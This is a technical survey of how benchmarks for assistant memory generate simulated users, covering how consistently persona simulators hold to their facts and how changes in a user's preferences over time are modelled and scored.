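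Many benchmarks are neither entirely conversation-first nor entirely ground-truth-first. Maharana and colleagues use LoCoMo's event graphs as the answer key for one task, in which a model summarizes what happened to a speaker. For the question-answering task, they took the answers from the finished conversations, in the original wording where possible. Spencer classifies *LongMemEval* as conversation-first, which seems a little unfair, since its experts settled each answer before a model wrote the evidence sessions. But it has no record of the rest of the user's life to check the filler against. *Personalize-then-Store* is ground-truth-first in that its plan contains the test questions and answers before any conversation exists, although the plan treats lasting facts as permanent once the assistant has learned them.

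Spencer's generator goes further by giving every fact a validity interval and by using a conventional program instead of a language model to draw up the life. A starting number, called a seed, determines all the program's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same life. For each fact, the program also sets the volatility class and the channel through which the assistant will learn it, which may be a chat or an email. The program distinguishes emails the user sent from those she received, because a claim by somebody else is weaker evidence about her.

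A language model, Amazon's Nova Pro, then writes each event up as a chat session or an email. Its instructions include a manifest, a list of facts the text must contain. A verifier checks the text against the manifest. If a fact is missing, the model writes the text again. After repeated failures, the text goes into the dataset with a warning. Finally, a program fills in question templates from the script without using the text.

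A designer can use code to ensure that a person in such a script has only one home at a time or that her age matches her date of birth, whereas instructing a language model to follow these rules only makes this likely.

Spencer's script-written lives vary less than one would expect from their number. The dataset has 14 users with short histories and six with nine-week histories. Those six belong to only two of the three available types, and users of the same type share the outline of their working lives. Spencer also acknowledges that the generated users are tidier than real ones.

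### Nadia's script

Suppose the program draws up the following script for Nadia.

| Fact | Value | True from | True until | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 2 May 1990 | Birth | No end | Permanent |
| Home | Leeds | 1 September 2016 | 1 March 2025 | Durable |
| Home | Bristol | 1 March 2025 | No end yet | Durable |
| Diet | Vegetarian | 1 January 2012 | No end yet | Slow-changing |
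| Job | Surveyor in Bristol | 10 March 2025 | No end yet | Durable |
| Lunch guest | Her brother, who wants steak | 20 April 2025 | 21 April 2025 | Ephemeral |

Each interval includes its first day but not its last, so Nadia has exactly one home on 1 March. The program can confirm this before making a manifest for each session. The model then writes the conversation text.

| Session date | Manifest | What Nadia says in the first draft | Verifier |
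|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Age 34; lives in Leeds; vegetarian | She is 34, lives in Leeds and is vegetarian. | Pass |
| 5 March | Job starts on 10 March | She starts a job in Bristol "next Monday". | Pass |
| 20 April | Her brother is coming to lunch and wants steak | She asks for a steak recipe. | Fail |
| 2 June | In the job since 10 March | She has been in the job about three months. | Pass |
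| 15 July | Lives in Bristol | She has lived in Bristol all her life. | Pass |

The April draft fails because it doesn't mention Nadia's brother, which leaves her diet in doubt. The second draft removes that doubt because Nadia explains that her brother is coming to lunch and has asked for steak. The verifier has to be fairly flexible to pass the March and June drafts, since neither contains the date in the manifest. It needs the session dates to check that "next Monday" and "about three months" are right.

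The July draft passes although it contradicts the script. The manifest requires the text to show that Nadia lives in Bristol, and it does. The model invented the rest of the sentence, and the verifier doesn't look for inventions. If $P$ is the set of facts in the manifest and $R$ is the set of facts in the text, the verifier checks that

$$P \subseteq R.$$

It does not limit what else $R$ contains. Spencer acknowledges this gap and leaves to future work a check for facts in the text that the script does not support. A separate test of whether the questions were answerable did expose one invented fact, but that test can easily miss inventions that leave the answers intact, so there were probably more.

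A longer manifest might be enough for Nadia. If the July manifest stated that she has lived in Bristol since 1 March and lived in Leeds before that, the model would be much less likely to invent a childhood in Bristol. But nobody can list every fact that a model might contradict, and a longer manifest would make a natural conversation harder to write, because the verifier requires Nadia to mention everything on it. The generator would need a separate list for facts that the model must not contradict but need not mention.

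Rejecting every invented detail would make simulated users sound unnatural, because real people mention the weather, a friend's name or a bad night's sleep. It would make more sense for the generator to compare each new detail with the script and with details from earlier sessions, reject the text if there is a conflict, and otherwise record the detail for later sessions. This would extend the summaries of *Personalize-then-Store* to the user's whole life. It would also be harder than what Spencer's verifier does, because the generator would have to find every claim in a text rather than look for a known fact.

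The questions come from the script, so invented details don't affect them. The answer to the template question "Where do I live?" is Leeds if Nadia asks on 1 February and Bristol if she asks on 1 September. The answer to "Where did I live in January?" is Leeds on either date.

Other templates give answers that no assistant could work out. On 1 September, the script gives 35 for "How old am I?" and six months for "How long have I lived in Bristol?", but no manifest includes Nadia's date of birth or her move. The benchmark's makers would have to drop these questions or add the missing facts to a session.

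## How well simulated users hold to their facts

Spencer's verifier passed Nadia's invented childhood in Bristol because it checks only for required facts. Several studies have measured how often a language model playing a person contradicts its instructions or itself, but most examine one conversation at a time.

The errors have different causes. A user simulator may contradict its persona, for example if the persona puts Nadia in Leeds and she says she lives in York. It may contradict one of its own earlier lines on a point the persona leaves open, for example if Nadia mentions her sister and later says she is an only child. It may also invent a fact that later sessions ignore. For example, Nadia might adopt a dog in April, then plan three weeks abroad in July without mentioning the dog. If the generator did not pass on the April session, the model that wrote the July session had no information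 about the dog.

### Three metrics for one conversation

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three metrics for a simulator that talks to another language model. Let $P$ be the simulator's persona and instructions, and $r_1, \ldots, r_T$ its lines. An LLM judge $J(x, y)$ returns 1 if $y$ is consistent with $x$ and 0 if not.

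- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that agree with the persona. The judge sees each line without the rest of the conversation.

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that conflict with none of the simulator's earlier lines. The judge reads the conversation so far, but not the persona.

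$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

- **Q&A consistency** is the simulator's average score on a quiz about its persona, repeated over the conversation. The judge writes $K = 5$ multiple-choice questions with answers $a_k$, and $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is the simulator's answer at turn $t$.

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

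The simulator still has the persona in its prompt during the quiz, so it can answer correctly even if it has just told its partner the opposite. The metrics therefore detect different errors.

| Error | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the persona | Yes | Only if an earlier line gave the persona's version | Only if the simulator also fails the quiz |
| Contradicting an earlier line | Only if the persona covers the point | Yes | Only if the persona covers the point and the simulator fails the quiz |
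| Inventing a fact that later sessions ignore | No, though the judge may object to the invention itself | Only if the judge reads every session and a later one contradicts the fact | No |

One published conversation shows how the first two metrics can diverge. The persona is Ethan, who grew up in small-town Wisconsin and works for a brewery as a sustainability coordinator. In his first line, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity. He goes on to describe a cliff rescue and how he joined the charity. The judge marked the first two lines as contradictions but passed the other three because they suited somebody who cares about the environment. The conversation scored 0.6, although all five lines are about the invented career. A line-to-line check would probably find nothing wrong, since the lines agree with each other.

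### Scores before and after training

Abdulhai and colleagues had their simulators play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. Only the chat partner's score depends mainly on biographical facts. The student has to keep to a learning style and the patient to a set of symptoms.

Thirty people rated sample lines for comparison with the judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The judge agreed with them on 75% to 90% of prompt-to-line verdicts, depending on the role, and on 90% to 94% of line-to-line verdicts. For Q&A consistency in open-ended chat, agreement was only 50%, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. The raters agreed with each other about 71% to 75% of the time. Their average Fleiss' kappa is 0.30 in the paper's table and 0.06 in its text. This measure discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Both values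 are low, so the judge's good agreement with people doesn't show that people share a clear standard of consistency.

As chat partners, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.87 and Mistral 7B scored 0.96. Their line-to-line scores were between 0.90 and 0.99. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B scored 0.97 and 0.99 on prompt-to-line consistency as chat partners, but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Even these fairly old models mostly kept to a written biography for one conversation, but their behavior was much less stable.

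A long history can contain many errors even with a score of 0.97. If a user writes ten lines in each of 50 sessions and the judge flags 2.6% of them, as it did for the 70B model, the history contains about 13 flagged lines.

As conversations grew to as many as 300 lines, prompt-to-line consistency fell for Llama 8B and Mistral, while line-to-line consistency rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that depart from the persona tend to agree with each other. In another published conversation, a woman from West Virginia copies her partner's remark about the parks of Duluth and then repeats it twice. In open-ended chat, however, Llama 8B's prompt-to-line score rose from 0.49 in ten-line conversations to 0.71 in 60-line ones, perhaps because longer conversations contain more lines with no biographical claim.

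Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 8B to be more consistent. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate lines from the collected conversations, then continued training with either KTO or PPO. KTO uses lines labelled as good or bad. In PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the simulator writes new lines, and training raises the probability of those the judge scores highly. The table gives the prompt-to-line scores.

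| Role | Before training | Supervised only | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

Reinforcement learning helped the simulated student and patient a great deal, but nearly all of the chat partner's improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. The training conversations came from all three small models, so Llama may simply have learned to write more like Mistral, which already scored 0.96.

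Training raised the chat partner's consistency score by 58.5% and cut its share of inconsistent lines from 38% to 2%. That is a 95% reduction in inconsistency, so the figure of "over 55%" in the paper's summary understates the result. The same judge supplied the reward and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from lines that suit that judge. The scores after training also measure only whether lines are consistent with the prompt, so they don't show whether the simulator contradicted details it had made up less often than before.

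### Reminding the simulator of its persona

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can repeat its instructions during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,200 conversations in which a simulated student with ADHD tells a friend about a school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models each played the student at two levels of ADHD severity. Every conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's.

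After every four turns, four language models rated the latest stretch of conversation on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Some students received a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. Others received one whenever a rating from turn 8 to turn 24 differed from the turn 4 rating by about 4.3 points or more. Each reminder applied only to the student's next reply.

The reminder either repeated the whole persona or told the model in two sentences to remember it. In another condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with those at turn 4 and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had changed.

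| Reminder | Timing | Rating at turn 4 | Rating at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

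Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear advantage over giving reminders on a fixed schedule. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, though the difference was not statistically significant at either level of severity alone. The effect of a reminder seems to have worn off quickly. When the whole persona was repeated on the fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 across intervals without one, although the second figure includes the early drop before any reminder.

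The specific instructions did best by far, but they used the same 18 symptoms as the final ratings. Leins and colleagues point out that this overlap may have improved the score more than the portrayal. The target was also the student's own behavior at turn 4, so the instructions would preserve a poor portrayal as faithfully as a good one.

None of this measures whether the student got a fact wrong. A student who stops mentioning distractions hasn't contradicted anything, just as Nadia doesn't contradict her persona by not mentioning Leeds. A generator that repeats the persona at the start of each session already gives this kind of reminder, which may limit drift within a session but cannot supply facts missing from the persona.

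### Audits of longer biographies

Sturgill and Choi (2026), in *CHRONODOSSIER*, examined longer personas by having seven models write 311 dossiers of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 words, each about one invented person. Every dossier starts from a record of permanent facts and a dated series of life phases. The model writes one section at a time, given only the relevant parts of the record and a short summary of the earlier sections. Automatic checks reject sections with the wrong chronology.

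In one test, the writer received either the whole record or only the fields that matched the section's topic. With the whole record, 29 of 100 sections contained an exact phrase from a field that did not match the topic. With only the matching fields, none did, and the sections covered the relevant facts about equally well.

A drawback of giving the writer a longer manifest for Nadia's July session is that the writer might copy details that don't belong in the conversation. An irrelevant detail may still be true, but one from a later phase of her life could put her in Bristol too early. The test finds only exact phrases, so it could miss paraphrased details.

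Sturgill and Choi also wrote questions from dossiers composed section by section, then asked GPT-5.1 to answer them from those dossiers and from others composed in one pass from the same records. It passed 95.5% of 202 question turns with the sectioned dossiers and 84.2% with the single-pass ones. The comparison favors the sectioned dossiers because the questions came from them, and an omitted detail lowers the score as much as a contradicted one. Judges using the audit's quality rubric look for contradictions and departures from the timeline, but they score these together with readability, length and other criteria. Average quality ranged from 48 for Qwen3 32B to 88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the audit gives no separate rate of contradiction.

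*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) gives a more direct count of inventions. It compares dated autobiographical entries written by a language model with the documented life of the person they describe. By the study's definition, 96.7% of days contained a scene that the record did not support. These scenes did not necessarily contradict the record, but the figure suggests how much a model may add when it writes about somebody's past, and any addition could conflict with a later entry.

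### Why separate sessions diverge

There seems to be little published evidence on how well simulators keep biographical facts the same across dated sessions. *Stable Personas* (2026) comes closest, using repeated conversations by the same simulated people. Their self-descriptions varied little between conversations, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 4.5 points on a scale spanning 36 points. But each conversation was an independent run from the same persona, so there were no earlier sessions to remember. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a persona's self-description with its later choices and replies, which also measures personality rather than facts such as a home or a job.

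There is a theoretical reason to expect more trouble with facts that the persona leaves out. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe human dialogue as a mixture over possible speakers. If $c$ is the text so far, $u$ the next line and $z$ the speaker's unobserved traits and state, then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

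A short persona fits many different people, so each session that starts from it can produce a different person. Kang and colleagues do not regard the resulting conflicts as errors by the model.

Suppose Nadia's persona doesn't mention siblings, and the model makes her an only child 30% of the time, gives her one brother 40% of the time and one sister 30% of the time. If two independent sessions both bring up the subject, they agree with probability

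$$0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34.$$

With five such sessions, the chance that all agree falls to about 1.5%. Kang and colleagues recommend adding each new trait to the context before the next request, or starting from a long life story that leaves fewer details unspecified.

The calculation also implies that a less varied simulator will contradict itself less. A model that gives every user one brother would be perfectly consistent on this point. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly found that Llama 8B wrote more diverse dialogue than Mistral but scored lower on prompt-to-line consistency. A high consistency score may therefore result from low variety as well as from reliability.

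### When consistency training penalizes change

Prompt-to-line consistency compares every line with the same persona. If Nadia's persona says she lives in Leeds but she moved to Bristol in March, then by this measure the judge should reject "I live in Bristol" in July and accept "I live in Leeds". Training on this reward would make the outdated answer more likely. It could also teach the simulator to avoid the subject, since a line that states no facts seldom contradicts the persona.

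A published therapy conversation shows something like this. The patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After the therapist presses him several times, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is less "put together" than he pretends. The judge marked the line as inconsistent with his persona, but a reserved man might well open up a little in therapy. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes, and they leave consistency across sessions to future work.

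They developed their metric because simulated patients often recover within a few turns. But with a fixed persona, the judge can't distinguish an instant cure from a recovery over six months. Line-to-line consistency has the same weakness if the judge ignores dates, since a user who reports living in Leeds in January and Bristol in July would appear to contradict themselves. The drift threshold that Leins and colleagues use would also trigger a correction if a student calmed down for a good reason.

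None of these metrics separates drift from legitimate change. A version that did so could replace the fixed persona with the user state on the date of each line:

$$C_{\text{dated}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P_t, r_t).$$

Here $P_t$ would contain what is true of Nadia on that date and the dated facts of her past. "I live in Bristol" would then fail in January and pass in July, while "I've lived in Bristol all my life" would fail in both months. A ground-truth-first generator already has the record needed to build $P_t$.

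*MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, has a record well suited to checking for drift. It divides sessions into chats and updates, and only an update can change the user's state. A checker could therefore count a new home address in a chat as drift, and compare a new address in an update with the change the generator intended. Preferences would be harder to check this way, because a request for a steak recipe does not settle what the user's diet is.

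## How simulators represent a change of preference

A generator that lets a user's tastes change needs rules for when a preference changes, what replaces it and what the user says about it. The simplest rules swap one preference for another on a chosen date. More elaborate ones connect preferences to each other and to events in the user's life. The rules limit what a benchmark can test. For example, if every change in the histories is permanent, an assistant can assume that all changes are permanent without lowering its score.

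### One preference at a time

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark with 20 invented users and more than 180 histories. The generator gives each user a persona and a general life history, then writes a separate history for each topic the user will discuss, such as food, travel or therapy. A topic history lists dated events, the preferences that go with them, any changes to those preferences and the reasons for the changes. GPT-4o then expands one stretch of a topic history at a time into a full conversation.

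In one example, a user says they like pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy. In a later session, the user mentions exploring gluten-free options. When the user next asks for food recommendations, the assistant should take the allergy into account. The user states the change in conversation, and sometimes the reason.

GPT-4o can miss an event while writing a conversation, which would leave a gap in the sequence of changes. To prevent this, the generator makes the model cite the relevant event before each turn and reread the finished conversation for omissions.

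Generating each topic's history separately keeps the cost to about $2 per user and topic. The generator can reuse the same sessions in histories of 10, 20 or 60 sessions and arrange them in several orders, because only sessions on the same topic have to stay in causal order. However, the initial preferences of different topics do not overlap, and no rule carries a change from one topic to another. For example, a gluten allergy should also affect where the user wants to eat on holiday, but if it appears only in the food history, the model that writes the travel sessions may never receive it.

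*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants follow changing preferences in a part called PersonaMem-Evo, where the same preference can change repeatedly. A preference has an ordered series of states $p^{(0)}, \ldots, p^{(k)}$, and each step may revise its strength, scope, style, period of validity or conditions. In the paper's example, a user prefers intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and prefers light trail walks after recovering. The last state is a partial return to the first, so an assistant that keeps only the two most recent states loses part of the explanation for the current preference.

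For each state, the generator writes a new conversation in which the user implies the preference, perhaps while asking for help with an email. It labels the conversation with the old state, the new state, the type of change and its position in the series. The benchmark has ten users and 505 questions. Some questions require the assistant to predict where a series is heading, and these depend on two to ten earlier preferences, with a median of six.

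Xu and colleagues also report how often an assistant answers every question about a chain of related preferences correctly, but these chains may not match the planned series. Xu and colleagues group a user's preferences into a chain if the preferences' cosine similarity, a measure of how alike their texts are, exceeds 70%. Tastes for intense hiking and for expensive hiking boots could end up in one chain even though neither replaced the other. There are 313 chains for 505 questions, fewer than two per chain on average.

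Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, spread the evidence of a change over more kinds of record. Their assistants carry out tasks such as ordering a delivery or booking travel for 56 users, who have more than 2,000 preferences between them. Between some of the tasks, a few of a user's preferences change in one of three ways: a new preference appears, an old one lapses, or an existing one takes a different form. Before task $i$, the assistant receives a batch of new records $\mathcal{H}_i$ and, if it has a memory, updates it:

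$$\mathcal{M}_i = \text{UPDATE}(\mathcal{M}_{i-1}, \mathcal{H}_i).$$

The records include conversations and logs of what the user browsed, searched for, ordered and reviewed. Many of them are irrelevant or misleading.

One published preference is that a user avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition. If the condition clears up and the preference lapses, the records might show the user ordering a hot curry, but the curry could be for a guest. Unlike a new preference, which shows up in what the user starts to choose, a lapsed one may show up only as an absence, such as no further requests for mild dishes. A fair test of a lapsed preference therefore needs either a remark from the user about the change or enough orders of spicy food to rule out a guest as the explanation.

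In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "emergence" events, in which a preference first appears, and "supplement" events, which add detail to it, but no events that replace one preference with another. Some users do contradict themselves within a session, such as one who asks for the biggest conference of the week, then finds the suggestion too crowded and wants something quieter. But Liu and colleagues add these reversals as noise, to imitate the way people write. An assistant that only adds to its profile of the user would probably do better on these histories than on those of VitaBench 2.0.

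### One event, several preferences

In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues let a single life event change several preferences together. The user's state at conversation $t$ is a list of values, $u_t = (v_{t,1}, \ldots, v_{t,K})$, one for each of $K$ preferences, and each value comes from a finite set. In slightly simplified notation, the state equation is

$$u_t = f(u_{t-1}, \ell_t, G; \phi).$$

The new state $u_t$ depends on the previous state $u_{t-1}$, a life event $\ell_t$, a graph $G$ that links related preferences, and the settings $\phi$ that control change. In the graph, for example, the user's diet affects their choice of restaurant, which affects their plans with friends. If no event changes anything, $u_t = u_{t-1}$.

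The generator applies the equation in four steps:

1. It decides at random whether a life event changes any preferences. The probability is 0.15, which Li and colleagues chose to fit data from real people.
2. If the event does, it selects a connected set of two to five preferences from the graph.
3. A language model invents one event that could change all of them, with a clearly different new value and a reason for each.
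4. A short conversation mentions the event without giving the new values.

With these settings, most life events do not change the user's preferences. A user with ten life events has a $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%, chance of keeping every preference.

One of their users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. On 26 September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen, and she responds warmly to a comparison with a calligraphy workshop. The generator records that she prefers emotional support in the form of stories. By November, after several life events, her recorded preference has changed to a step-by-step plan. On 4 December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the assistant has to choose from five replies. One tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which fits her old preference. The correct reply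 gives her three steps for the next day.

The generator chooses which preferences will change, and then the language model invents an event to explain the change. In real life, the event comes first. An invented event may also be able to explain more than one change. In October, for example, a fire and the community's rebuilding of Chen's restaurant change the tone she wants from serene to joyful. Her neighbors' help might well have that effect, but a fire could also leave someone wanting more serenity.

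Li and colleagues had three annotators read the user's side of each event conversation, along with the earlier value, and choose the user's new preference from five options. The majority chose the recorded value for 52 of 60 items, so most of the invented events suggest the intended preference to a reader who is looking for one. However, the annotators had an easier task than the assistant because they did not have to find the event among six months of conversations or work out which preference it affected.

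### The date of the change and the date of the remark

Li and colleagues record when a preference changes separately from when the user last expressed it, because the two dates can differ, as the session date and event date do for Nadia's job. The gap is often longer for preferences, because people announce a new job within days but few announce that they now prefer shorter recipes.

Suppose Nadia likes elaborate recipes until a new job leaves her little time to cook.

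| Day | What happens | Current preference | Last preference she expressed | Days since she expressed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | She asks for an elaborate recipe | Elaborate | Elaborate | 0 |
| 45 | She mentions the new job and its long hours | Quick | Elaborate | 35 |
| 60 | She asks what to cook | Quick | Elaborate | 50 |

If the generator kept only the date of the change, its record for day 60 would show a 15-day-old preference, but not that Nadia had never asked for a quick recipe or that her latest statement on the subject was out of date. If it kept only the date of that statement, it would have no record that the statement had become wrong.

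The two dates also help in writing questions. If $\tau_i$ is the day the user last expressed preference $i$ and $d_t$ is the day of the current conversation, the generator can test the preference once $d_t - \tau_i$ exceeds 30 days. A change does not reset $\tau_i$, so the generator can test Nadia's taste in recipes as soon as it changes on day 45. If an assistant then fails, researchers can check whether the history omitted the preference, the assistant recalled it incorrectly, or the assistant recalled an earlier value and failed to update it.

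### Facts, habits and tastes

HorizonBench applies one rule to every kind of preference. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead divides what can change about a user into three categories, each with its own types of change. The examples in the table all come from one user, who tried to relieve back pain at New Year.

| Category | Possible changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute: what the user has or is | Add, remove, modify | Adds home gym equipment |
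| Habit: what the user does regularly | Acquire, adjust, drop | Acquires a routine of strength training three times a week |
| Preference: what the user tends to choose | Shift, refine | Refines a general approach to fitness into structured workouts based on data |

The benchmark follows ten users for 15 months, divided into five quarters. For each quarter, the generator writes a background for the user that covers the season, major events and personal circumstances. It then draws a few changes that fit this background and the user's previous state, and gives each a reason that refers to the background. Unlike in HorizonBench, the cause comes before the change. A summary of the previous quarter helps the changes build on each other.

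Habits can also end when their cause does. In one example, a user starts running in the morning to train for a marathon and stops after the race. Xie and colleagues found that temporary habits sometimes failed to end, so a language model checks for this and other common faults and refers uncertain cases to people. In a pilot study, checking every pair of events by hand had taken more than five hours per user.

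The three categories are supposed to change at different rates, with attributes changing abruptly, habits over the medium term and tastes gradually. But the generator updates all of them between quarters. A gradual move from fast food to healthier meals therefore happens in a few steps at most, and a habit that lasts three weeks has no obvious place in the state. The difference in rates must come from how often items in each category change and by how much. There are 383 changes in total, or about 38 per user.

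The assistant has to infer these changes from logs of 16 apps, which average 2.2 million tokens per user, because no user states them outright. Every set of changes has to show up in at least one chain of related events. For example, one user receives a certification by email, announces it on LinkedIn and then uses it in a WhatsApp exchange. People judged that 98% of 190 sampled chains plausibly reflected the intended change, though a chain could fit other changes equally well.

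Xie and colleagues tested five memory systems at the end of each quarter. As the history grew, the systems reconstructed the user's state less accurately, but their accuracy on personalized tasks stayed about the same. No system was good at both keeping facts that remained true and replacing those that had changed. The authors attributed more than 93% of failures to what the memory retrieved rather than to the model that wrote the answer. A task such as recommending a gym may give the system a better clue about what to retrieve than a request to reconstruct the user's profile does, which could explain why only the reconstruction got worse.

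### Different behavior without a different taste

A user can also behave differently from one week to the next without any change of preference. Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, simulate this with the belief-desire-intention model, a theory of how people decide what to do. Each part has a specific meaning in their simulator:

- **Beliefs** include a long-term part, which is the user's profile, and a short-term part, which is a language model's estimate of what is happening to the user given the time, place, weather and recent events.
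- **Desires** are nine things the user might want from an assistant in that situation, which the simulator retrieves from a large pool.
- **An intention** is the one desire that the user acts on.

The simulator ranks the nine desires by how well they suit the user and the situation, and discards any that contradict either. It then draws the intention at random. The desire with rank $r_i$ has the probability

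$$P(I_i) = \frac{\exp(-r_i)}{\sum_k \exp(-r_k)}.$$

If all nine remain, the user acts on the first with a probability of 63%, the second with 23% and the third with 9%. The user therefore usually does what best suits the situation, but an assistant could not predict every request.

Time affects how often the user makes a request. The simulator moves the user along a route through the day, and at each point an event occurs with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta T})$, where $\Delta T$ is the time since the last event. This probability starts at one half and approaches 1 as $\Delta T$ grows.

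Suppose Nadia dislikes crowds. On a dry evening, she might ask for a quiet walking route home from work. In heavy rain, she might ask which bus is likely to be emptiest. Her request changed because of the weather, so an assistant would be wrong to conclude that she no longer likes walking.

In LifeSim, users' long-term preferences stay the same. In its long-horizon test, the user reveals preferences in the first scenario of a series, and the assistant has to apply them in the last, together with what it has since learned about the user's circumstances. The test therefore doesn't penalize an assistant that never revises a stored preference, but it can detect one that mistakes a change in circumstances for a change in preferences.

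### Where the models differ

The six models differ on four questions about a change of preference. The table describes what each model's rules specify, though a language model may add other changes when it writes the text.

| Model | Does a change have a cause? | Do related preferences move together? | Can a change be partial or reversed? | Does the user announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem | Yes, with a recorded reason | Not across topics | Possibly, through further updates | Yes |
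| PersonaMem-Evo | In some cases, such as an injury | No, each series follows one preference | Both | No |
| VitaBench 2.0 | In some cases, such as a stomach condition | Several can change at once, but without explicit links | Partial changes, and preferences can lapse | Usually not |
| HorizonBench | Yes, a life event | Yes, two to five | No partial changes, and no rule for reversals | The event, but not the new preference |
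| DynamicMem | Yes, such as a season or life event | Yes, including facts and habits | Both, with reversals mainly in habits | No |
| LifeSim | Only behavior changes, with the situation | Long-term preferences stay fixed | Long-term preferences stay fixed | There is no change to announce |

A recorded cause makes a change easier to justify in an answer key, but some preferences end without any event. Nadia might want light meals for a few weeks and then stop wanting them. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) treats this as a separate property of a benchmark. It uses the term time-based expiry for information that stops being valid only because its time has run out, without being replaced or corrected. Marathon training in DynamicMem is similar, but it ends because of the race. PersonaMem-Evo can revise how long a preference holds, so it seems better suited to including such cases.

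Links between preferences affect which inferences a benchmark counts as correct. If Nadia starts eating meat, an assistant might reasonably suggest a different kind of restaurant as well. HorizonBench includes links of this kind. In a benchmark that changes each preference separately, her record may still list a preference for vegetarian restaurants, and the assistant would lose a point for the same inference. The assistant can't see the generator's rules, so its score depends partly on whether it links the same preferences as the generator does.

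Partial changes are probably common in real life, but they are harder to score. Li and colleagues require the new value to be clearly different from the old one, which lets them use the old value as a wrong answer. If a vegetarian started eating fish, most vegetarian recipes would still be good suggestions. A question about dinner could distinguish the old diet from the new one only if the answer had to include fish or the scoring allowed partial credit.

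In HorizonBench, the user openly mentions the cause of a preference change, so the assistant can tell that something may have changed but has to infer what. In DynamicMem, the assistant may also have to infer the cause from a series of purchases and messages. A low score on each benchmark can therefore reflect a different weakness. For example, an assistant might recognize the consequences of a new job when the user mentions it, but fail to notice the job in a calendar.

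### When the user reacts to the assistant

An assistant can itself cause a preference to change. Nadia might try a lentil dish that the assistant suggested and start cooking it every week, or receive so many lentil recipes that she never wants to see another. A state equation for such a user would need the assistant's previous replies, $a_{t-1}$, as an additional input:

$$u_t = f(u_{t-1}, \ell_t, a_{t-1}).$$

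A prewritten history cannot show how the tested assistant would have affected the user's preferences, because another model wrote the replies in it. For example, Mei Ling Chen's taste for stories seems to begin with a reply, since she asks the assistant for more after it makes the calligraphy comparison. But the generator wrote both that reply and her messages. The tested assistant receives the same user in December no matter how it would have comforted her in September.

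In AMemGym, the user simulator talks to the tested assistant live. Each session opens with a prewritten line, and the simulator then improvises its replies to the assistant. It may ask a follow-up question after a good reply or ask for an explanation after an unclear one.

The assistant still cannot change the user's preferences, because Cheng and colleagues fix the whole sequence of states before the first conversation. They instruct the language model that selects the changes to make them gradual, to change values that depend on each other together, and to prioritize values that have not changed often. The last instruction spreads change across the user's life more evenly than one would expect in a real person.

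The simulator also must not reveal any value that the benchmark tracks, except in the opening line. If team size is tracked, for example, the simulator can't answer when the assistant asks how many people the user manages. This rule ensures that all assistants receive the same information, which makes their scores comparable. But it also means that an assistant gains nothing from asking a sensible question like this one, and that the user may seem evasive. The rule probably also contributes to the simulator's high score for consistency with the recorded states, which annotators put at 99.2% across 40 conversations, because a user who says little about those states has few opportunities to contradict them.

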